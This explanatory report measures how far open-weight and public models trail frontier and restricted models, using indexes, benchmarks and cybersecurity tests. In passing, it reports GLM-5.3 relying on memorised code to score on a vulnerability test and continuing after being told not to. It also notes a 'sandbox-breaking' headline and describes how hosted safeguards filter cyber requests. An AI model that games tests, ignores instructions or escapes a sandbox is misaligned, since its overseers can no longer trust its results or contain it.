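# How far public language models trail the frontier, and whether they will keep improving

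## What counts as a public model, and what is it compared with?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text and other data to write prose and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Some companies that build these models publish the finished model as a file that anyone can download. Others keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. The strongest developers usually also have models that they offer only to a few vetted customers, or to nobody outside the company.

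People often say that public models lag the frontier, meaning the highest capability that anyone has reached at a given date. The phrase can mean that the models anyone may download trail the best models anyone may rent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The phrase can also mean that all public models, rented or downloaded, trail what the laboratories run internally. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that their next models beat every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

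These gaps can move in opposite directions. When a laboratory releases a model it had kept to itself, the gap between released and unreleased models shrinks, but the gap between downloadable models and the best rented ones grows, even though the downloadable models haven't changed. So a figure for "the lag" means little unless we know whether its frontier includes unreleased models.

### Four levels of access

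The most open level is the downloadable model. Training a model means adjusting a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls a model "open-weight" when anyone can download its weights and freely modify them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer, copy it, pass it on, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change how it behaves. The developer cannot recall the weights, and licence terms do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work that the licence explicitly prohibited. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current model at this level.

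Open-weight is a narrower idea than open source, which traditionally means that others can inspect and rebuild the whole system. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. Developers rarely publish the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This report focuses on the weights because they are enough to use and alter a model.

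The next kind of access is general hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own or a partner's computers, and customers send requests and get answers back. One example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Any paying subscriber can use it, and any developer can use it for $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received (a token is a fragment of a word), according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2 are both public models, because an ordinary person can use either, but only Kimi is open-weight. Fable is a closed model, which means a model whose weights stay with the developer, whether or not the public can use it.

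At the restricted level, the developer chooses its customers. Organisations that want Claude Mythos 5.2 must apply through one of two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, companies with an enterprise subscription can use the model without going through the cybersecurity programme, but only to scan code for vulnerabilities with a product called Claude Security.

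The last level is internal use, where the developer tests or uses a model without offering it to outside customers. Models at this level often have no public name. Exame mentions a research version of Claude that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a proof that the communities behind the Lean proof-checking software said they had formally verified. Otherwise, outsiders mostly have to rely on what insiders choose to tell them, and some of that is salesmanship. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an Amazon event on 1 December that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. His remark is evidence that OpenAI has something coming, but it doesn't show how far ahead of public models it is.

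### What a hosted service controls

People who download a model's weights have the model itself, but users of a hosted model get only what the service returns. The developer can change that from one day to the next without changing the weights.

The launch of the first Fable model in June 2026 illustrates how much there is to control. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes filters that sent prompts on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Another filter watched for distillation, the practice of training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic also kept all prompts and responses for 30 days, with no opt-out, so that it could look for new kinds of attack. When the system detected somebody trying to build a competing frontier model, it made Fable less useful to them without telling them.

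The developer can also shut off access entirely. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reports that Anthropic withdrew its most capable models worldwide that same month after a US export control order. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5. It could not have cut off access to a model that people had already downloaded.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Safeguards limit what a user can get from a model. They include filters, monitoring, account checks and refusal training, which teaches the model itself to turn down certain requests. How much they limit is usually hard to see from outside, because the public rarely gets to compare a model with and without them. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, allow something close to that comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026)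 describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Their weights are identical, but Fable is available to everyone and Mythos only to vetted users.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that came with the release, explains how the cybersecurity filter works. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and flags any that look related to cybersecurity. Flagged requests go to a second language model, trained as a classifier, which together with the probe determines whether to block them. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked requests instead.

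In cybersecurity this cancels the newer model's advantage. The filter fired consistently on every cyber capability test that Anthropic ran, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic did not report separate cyber scores for it. ExploitBench gives a rough idea of what the public is missing. The test gives a model known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and counts how many of 16 steps towards a working attack it completes. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 completed 11.8 steps on average, while Opus 4.8 completed 5.56 in figures that iTnews reported in June. The two numbers come from different rounds of testing, so the comparison is approximate, but the public version of this model seems to complete about half as many steps as the restricted version.

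Outside the filtered subjects, the difference is small. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks that a model does by typing commands, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic gives each score a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the difference is about twice its own standard error and probably real. The filters are the obvious explanation, since the two models have the same weights and some of the tasks are in computational biology, where the filters are likely to be triggered. The newer 5.2 models scored almost the same on a related set of scientific tasks, with Anthropic reporting 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos.

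Safeguards also block harmless work. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and that the filters will continue to block some benign requests. For example, they let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers need the second skill more often, though defenders may also have good reasons to use it. Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on most general tests, but its filters block requests more readily, so a security engineer without special access may get further with Opus 5. The best public model overall is therefore not necessarily the best one for a particular person's work.

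The blocked capability still exists, and Anthropic describes getting round its safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible. The question of how capable Fable 5.1 is therefore has two answers, one for the service ordinary customers use and one for the weights behind it. Published tables sometimes mix the two. In the comparison table on Anthropic's product page, the "Fable 5.2" column lists 89.6% for rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, but the number is labelled, in small text below it, as belonging to Mythos 5.2.

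Open-weight models have little or no such distinction between a public version and a version without safeguards. The filters around Fable run on Anthropic's servers, whereas a downloaded model has only the safeguards that training put into its weights. Özcan and colleagues note that users can remove these by fine-tuning at little cost.

OpenAI faces a similar problem with its strongest line of models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity and said that this called for stronger safeguards. The classification means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

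### How capability gets a number

All of these comparisons depend on a measure of capability. The basic one is a benchmark, such as Terminal-Bench, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. A benchmark score is the share of those tasks that a model got right under particular conditions, including how long it could think, which tools it had, and how many attempts were averaged. Because conditions vary, honest measurements of the same model can differ. Anthropic measured Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the public leaderboard listed it at 44.5%. A benchmark also can no longer separate the best models once they get nearly everything right, and Anthropic dropped a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberGym for this reason.

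A combined index tries to get round the limits of any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which estimates one capability score per model from its results on many benchmarks. The difficulty is that no two models have taken quite the same tests, and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch's method estimates both things at once. Each model *m* gets a capability C, each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

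σ(α<sub>b</sub> × (C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope describes how quickly scores climb around that point. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results. This lets a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 appear on one scale even if they share no benchmark, provided that other models link them. The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores mean anything. And a single number hides the profile underneath it: a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at long computer tasks can land on the same score as one that is middling at both.

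An index also carries over any ambiguity in its component scores. Mozilla notes that a different combined score, from the firm Artificial Analysis, rates Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as deployed systems, including their fallbacks. That is the right choice for a customer deciding what to buy, but it may understate what the weights can do.

The task time horizon measures capability in units that are easier to picture. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and plots each model's success rate against the time the people needed. Success falls as tasks get longer, and the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. Mozilla gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, which means that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. It does not mean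 that the model works for 12 hours or can be left alone for that long. A stricter standard gives a much shorter horizon. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. The gap between half an hour and 12 hours presumably reflects both newer models and the looser 50% standard.

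A shortfall on any of these measures can be described as a capability gap or as a lag. The capability gap is the difference in score between the leading and trailing groups on the same date. The lag is the time since the leading group first reached the trailing group's current level. If the frontier rises at a steady rate, the gap is the rate multiplied by the lag. A group that trails by four months has a gap of 4 points when the frontier rises 12 points a year, and 8 points when it rises 24. So the gap can double while the lag stays the same, and two people looking at the same models can disagree about whether the trailing group is falling further behind.

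### Three claims about the future

Discussions of where public models are heading tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One is that public models will not get worse, so the public will still be able to do next year whatever it can do with a model today. For someone who has downloaded weights, this means only that the file keeps working and that there is hardware to run it. For a customer of a hosted service, it means that some company keeps selling something at least as good, with safeguards that still allow the same work.

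Another claim is that public models will get better. This requires new progress, whereas the claim that nothing gets worse would be true even if the public only ever had today's models. It also allows for setbacks, because a trend can rise over several years even if the best model is unavailable for a month.

The boldest claim is that public models will catch up with the frontier. If public and unreleased models both gain 10 points a year, public models improve but the gap stays the same. Public models could also catch up because the leading laboratories stopped making progress for long enough. Anyone who makes this claim has to say which frontier they mean, since an open-weight model could match the best hosted model while both remained well behind an unreleased one.

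## How far do open-weight models trail the best released closed models?

On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, by Raschka's count. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over the first five months of the year, or six months under a stricter definition of catching up. These figures leave out restricted and unreleased models, and the lag would be at least as long if they were included.

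### How to calculate the lag

The lag on date t follows from two quantities. O(t) is the highest score that any open-weight model has reached by that date, and T(s) is the first date on which a released closed model scored s or more. Then

lag(t) = t − T(O(t)).

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, does the same subtraction, but only for the days on which a new open-weight model takes the lead.

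Between those days O(t) stays the same, so the lag grows by one day every day. When a better open-weight model comes out, the lag usually drops, because the new model matches a more recent closed one. A lag measured on release day is therefore a low point. Suppose a new open-weight leader appears every 80 days, and each one is 60 days behind at launch. The lag then climbs from 60 to 140 days before it drops again, and averages 100 days.

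The lag depends on when closed models first reached the open-weight leader's score, so a new closed model widens the capability gap immediately but doesn't change the lag on the day it comes out. In June 2026, for example, yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind because it scored 51 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 on that index, but this didn't affect the estimate.

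### The lag in early December 2026

Raschka's scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1. The firm's Intelligence Index changes its tests from one version to the next, so it is awkward for comparing models released years apart. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability and shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same theory, which comes from educational testing. The two indexes use different units, so their points are not equivalent.

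| Open-weight model | Score | First public closed model to reach that score | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days (4 November) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days (1 December) | 177 days |

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days later. No open-weight model beat Kimi in the following 29 days, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

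Amazon published Ergo's weights during that time, but this did not shorten the overall lag because Ergo scored lower than Kimi. Ergo is the best American open-weight model, and its lag is 177 days. The two models' lags differ by 84 days, the time between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The capability gap moved quite differently. Fable 5.2 led the public closed models on 3 December with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi and 45 more than Ergo. Anthropic had released it on 9 November, five days after Kimi's weights came out. The lag went from 68 to 69 days on the day of the release, as it would have done without it. An open-weight model that scored exactly 368 on 3 December would still have been 24 days behind. The lag falls to zero only when an open-weight model reaches a score no later than the first closed model does. The trend line in Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM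 Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) had that happening on 3 December.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at launch, a short lag compared with the other releases for which Raschka gives a number. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 95 days. Including Ergo's 175 days, the lags at launch range from about two months to about six. These launches are too few and too unevenly spaced to show a trend.

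All of these figures are also somewhat coarse because the closed frontier rises in steps. Fable 5.1 was the first public closed model to score at least 337, but it may have scored higher. Kimi would have had the same lag with any score between the previous closed record and Fable 5.1's.

### Epoch's averages

The lag rises and falls over time, so an average over a longer period is more informative than a measurement on a single date. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the lag was between 5 and 22 months, but the models it covered are now several generations old, so that estimate is only of historical interest.

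Epoch AI's *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Luke Emberson, October 2025) covers the period since January 2023. Emberson tracked the best ECI score at each date, both overall and among open-weight models. For each score that open-weight models had matched, he measured how much later they reached it. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average capability gap was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

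Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is not statistically significantly different from the closed model's. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, even though it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Llama 3.1 405B likewise matched the best closed model of its day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch says the gap closed completely until OpenAI released o1-mini. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at launch. He uses a different index, which may account for some of the disagreement, but he also makes no allowance for measurement error. Without that allowance, Llama would have been behind in Epoch's table too, since it scored 128.05 and Claude scored 130.00.

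*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), a follow-up by Jack Edwards and Emberson, estimates the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on that day and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not yet significantly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured.

Epoch decides what is "significantly better" with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data used. The procedure repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's ECI score each time. If the open-weight model beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these runs, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. Epoch compares scores only within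 the same run, because a change in the data can raise or lower both models' scores together.

The average lag was four months, or six months if the open-weight model's main ECI estimate must strictly exceed that of the closed model it is catching up with. The average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch notes that the four-month lag it found in May is slightly longer than the lag it found in October. This is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind, because four months is well inside the October interval and the two studies calculated the lag differently. The October study averaged across score levels over nearly three years, while the May study averaged across days over five months.

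### Why 8 points can mean 4 months or 8.5

Epoch compares open-weight models' 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, has an ECI score of 150.0, and GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, has a score of 158.2. OpenAI took about 8.5 months to gain those 8 points, so it seems odd that open-weight models lag by only four months.

Epoch published the scores and release dates, so anyone can check how much of this comes from the allowance for measurement error. The table below applies the strict rule, then a looser one under which an open-weight model matches any closed model that scores up to 3 points higher. The 3-point margin is only a rough substitute for Epoch's test, which has no fixed margin.

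| Dates in 2026 | Best open-weight model (ECI) | First closed model ahead, strict rule | Lag | First closed model more than 3 points ahead | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | o3, April 2025 | 260–285 days | GPT-5, August 2025 | 147–172 days |
| 27 January–19 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 173–255 days | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 70–152 days |
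| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153–191 days | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 74–112 days |
| Average over all days | | | 213 days | | 115 days |

Under the strict rule, the average lag is seven months, a month more than Epoch reports, perhaps because Epoch included other models or treated some dates differently. With the 3-point margin, the lag is 3.8 months, close to Epoch's four. The margin therefore shortens the lag by two months in Epoch's figures and by about three in this rougher calculation. The same scores give an average capability gap of 8.2 points, which also agrees with Epoch's figure.

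The rest of the puzzle comes from using GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the reference points. The closed frontier stayed at about 150 from GPT-5's release until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, then rose quickly. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 157.7 on 5 March, seven weeks before GPT-5.5 and half a point below it. The frontier therefore rose 7.5 points in the roughly three and a half months between the day before Gemini 3 Pro's release and the release of GPT-5.4 Pro. The 8.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also include long periods before and after that rise when the frontier barely moved.

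A longer period gives a better rate for converting points to months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, so the closed frontier rose by about 1.3 points a month. At that rate, 8 points is six months of progress, the same as Epoch's strict figure. If we subtract 3 points for measurement error, the remaining 5 points are a little under four months, roughly Epoch's headline figure. The gaps in points and months therefore agree when both treat measurement error the same way.

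### Four months or six?

Closed models first passed the open-weight leader's estimated level about six months ago, and four months ago their lead became too large for chance to plausibly explain. The four-month figure is closer to the shortest lag that the data allow than to a best guess, since an open-weight model only has to win 5% of the runs to count as having caught up.

This also means that poor measurement makes open-weight models look closer to closed ones. If a model has been tested on only a few benchmarks, its score varies more from run to run, which makes it harder to show that an older closed model is better. Adding more test results could then lengthen the reported lag even if the new results agreed perfectly with the old ones.

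The strict rule has a different weakness, in that the lag it gives can depend on score differences too small to mean anything. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.22, just above the 148.13 of OpenAI's o3-pro. If Kimi had scored a tenth of a point less, its lag would have been 58 days longer, because the first closed model to reach its score would have been o3-pro in June 2025 rather than GPT-5 in August. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.5 runs from about 145 to 155, so a tenth of a point is far too small a difference for the index to detect.

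For most purposes, six months seems the better summary of the lag in early 2026, because it treats open-weight and closed models alike. Four months is more useful to someone estimating how soon a closed model's abilities might be available for download, who would rather guess too early than too late. Raschka's 93 days is best compared with the six months, since he also counts from the first closed model to reach the score. His figure is half as long, but it measures the lag on a single day, using a different index, a month after a strong open-weight release. Showing that the lag shrank during 2026 would require a series of such figures.

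### What a point is worth

According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the ECI corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that still holds, a closed model with an 8-point lead can handle tasks about three times as long as the leading open-weight model can (2^(8/5) ≈ 3). That is a substantial difference for anyone who wants to hand over a whole day's work, and "four months behind" does not convey it well.

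The number of months a point represents also changes when Epoch recalculates the index. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and new test results can change every other model's score. In October 2025 Epoch compared its 7-point gap to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, which were released less than four months apart. Its table at the time had them about 6 points apart. In the May 2026 table they are only 2.7 points apart, mostly because o3's score rose from 144.2 to 147.3. Some of this may reflect a change in presentation, since the older table gave separate scores for different effort settings. Either way, converting a gap from one edition into months using scores from another is unreliable.

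Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low. The estimate includes only models with enough public test results, and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026.

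The choice of index can make an even bigger difference. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has the longest lag in yaroslavvb's data, at 9.8 months, because it only matched Claude 3 Opus on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On the ECI it scored 133.1, well above Claude 3 Opus at 127.0, and the first closed models to pass it were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released three and a half months before it. Haselhorst recalculated the lag of each leading open-weight model with ECI scores and also got a curve that differed meaningfully from one based on Artificial Analysis' index.

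## How much does that lag depend on the task and the test?

The overall lag of four to six months is an average over many benchmarks. On particular kinds of test, estimates from 2026 range from about four to ten months. The lag tends to be longer on tests whose questions developers haven't seen, and probably on tasks with many dependent steps. Models that people can run on their own graphics card are further behind still. None of these estimates counts unreleased models, although some of the cybersecurity estimates include restricted models.

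### Public and private benchmarks

A benchmark is public if anyone can look up its questions, and private if its organisers keep them secret. Ihle and colleagues (2026) collected about 110 data points from nine public and eight private benchmarks for *How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

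For each benchmark, the study sets a series of score levels, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each level is the time from when the first closed model reaches it to when the first open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

The study can count several lags for a single open-weight release, because the release may match several earlier closed models at once. In the discussion below the study, a reader raised the case of DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, doing well on a puzzle test called ARC-AGI-2. That would produce one lag of about 5 months, against closed models from November 2025, and another of 8 to 9 months, against the weaker Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. The formula in the previous section would record only the 5 months, because it uses only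 the highest score the open-weight model reached. The study's figures are therefore longer than a lag measured on release day. The closest comparison is Epoch AI's average of 3.5 months from October 2025, which also covered every score level. Counting every score level doesn't explain the difference between public and private benchmarks, since the study treats both the same way.

The results also depend partly on judgement. Few benchmarks test every model, so the study drops a data point if an untested model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made these decisions, and the human researchers overruled some of them, always to keep a data point that Opus had dropped.

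One of the private benchmarks is Ihle's own WeirdML, which gives a model 19 unusual machine-learning problems and runs the code it writes. The model gets five tries in each run, and the best one counts. An earlier analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), found that 11 months after o1-preview's release, open-weight models still had not matched its advance on WeirdML. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on some other benchmarks after 4.3 months but fell short on this one.

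The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern within a single model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, alongside several closed models. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
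| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The science and mathematics scores are a poor measure of the lag, because all three models are close to the maximum. On the mathematics tests, the wording of the prompt changes scores by more than the models differ from each other. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

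The software tests are more informative. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the lag on that test was probably more than four months.

Another public test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, supports Z.ai's view of its model. GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points behind Opus 4.8, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* (2026). On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Opus 4.8.

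### Why open-weight models do better on public tests

One possible cause is contamination, where a model's training data contained the test questions or their answers, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. The security firm Irregular found a clear case when it planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The remembered code gave the model an early clue in some runs and supported a finding it had already made in others. The model repeatedly output memorised code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to.

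Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the weights. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so contamination can explain why open-weight models look closer on public tests only if it raises their scores more than closed models' scores. Irregular's experiment didn't measure that difference.

Developers can also tune a model to a popular test without training on its answers, by training on similar tasks and keeping whatever changes raise the score. The model does improve at that kind of task, but the improvement may not carry over to other work. Ihle and colleagues suspect that open-weight developers do some of both. They also speculate that the lag is even longer on real work than on private benchmarks, because the large closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

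A third explanation is that the public and private benchmarks test different skills. The lag in the study was longest for reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so these data cannot show whether open-weight models did worse because the questions were secret or because they tested reasoning.

Researchers could separate these causes by writing new questions for an old public test, matched to the originals in type and difficulty, and running both open-weight and closed models on them. If the open-weight models' scores fell further, contamination would be the likely cause. If their scores held up on the new questions but not on other kinds of task, the cause would be tuning or a real difference in skill.

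New versions of existing benchmarks don't quite do this, because they are usually harder as well. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). The drop suggests that the older version has little room left to separate strong models. It isn't evidence of contamination, since closed models may have dropped just as far. GLM-5.3's reported 88.2 is slightly above the 87.27% that GPT-6 Astra scored in independent testing, though the two results come from different set-ups. For similar reasons, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that it's a mistake to compare all historical models on one set of benchmarks.

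The lag may also be shorter than 8 to 10 months. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. This probably doesn't explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores.

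Some private questions may also have leaked to closed developers. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The organisers of ARC-AGI send their questions to closed developers' servers whenever they test a closed model. Ihle and colleagues point out that both kinds of exposure would raise closed scores and lengthen the lag. Luck would do the same, because the first model to reach a level has often scored well partly by chance, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones.

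The public figure is also flawed, since several public benchmarks rely on scores that developers reported themselves. For work unlike any popular test, the private figure is probably closer to the true lag, though somewhat too high. But open-weight models do not always trail far behind on hard software tests. GLM-5.3 ranked second on the independent benchmark FrontierSWE, behind Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* (2026).

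### Cybersecurity

Several organisations have measured the lag in cybersecurity separately. The most detailed published comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which used two kinds of test.

The 70 narrow tasks each test a particular security skill, and they range from problems for people with a technical background but little security knowledge to problems for people with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

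The other tests require a model to carry out a long attack on simulated computer networks from start to finish without help. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or couldn't stay on course through such a long task. AISI also treats the seven-month lag as weaker evidence than the four-month lag, because it has only a few of these networks. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected real network.

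AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but the models differ widely in price. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. The lag at equal cost may be shorter, though extra runs don't help a model that gets stuck at the same step every time.

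AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the lag has shortened in its tests. Ihle and colleagues, however, found that the lag has grown since DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025. Both findings could be true, because AISI tested only cybersecurity and its 2026 result depends on two models.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is consistent with AISI's results on narrow tasks. CAISI found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 in overall capability, a lag of about six months. To combine its test results, CAISI used a simpler version of Epoch's formula that leaves out the slopes.

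CAISI tested the strongest closed models with their filters switched off, so its results compare the capabilities of the underlying models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% without its filters. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32% in a later CAISI assessment. Ordinary customers get closed models only with filters, so the gap in cybersecurity between the closed and open models available to them may be smaller than these results suggest.

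Another estimate falls between AISI's two figures. Lyptus Research measured models' task time horizons on 291 cybersecurity tasks and found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). Lyptus also found that the time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures hold, the best open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. The horizons depend heavily on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million.

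### Why Epoch and AISI can both be right

In October 2026 Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), examined GLM-5.3. They used the Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores:

| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
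| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 171 |

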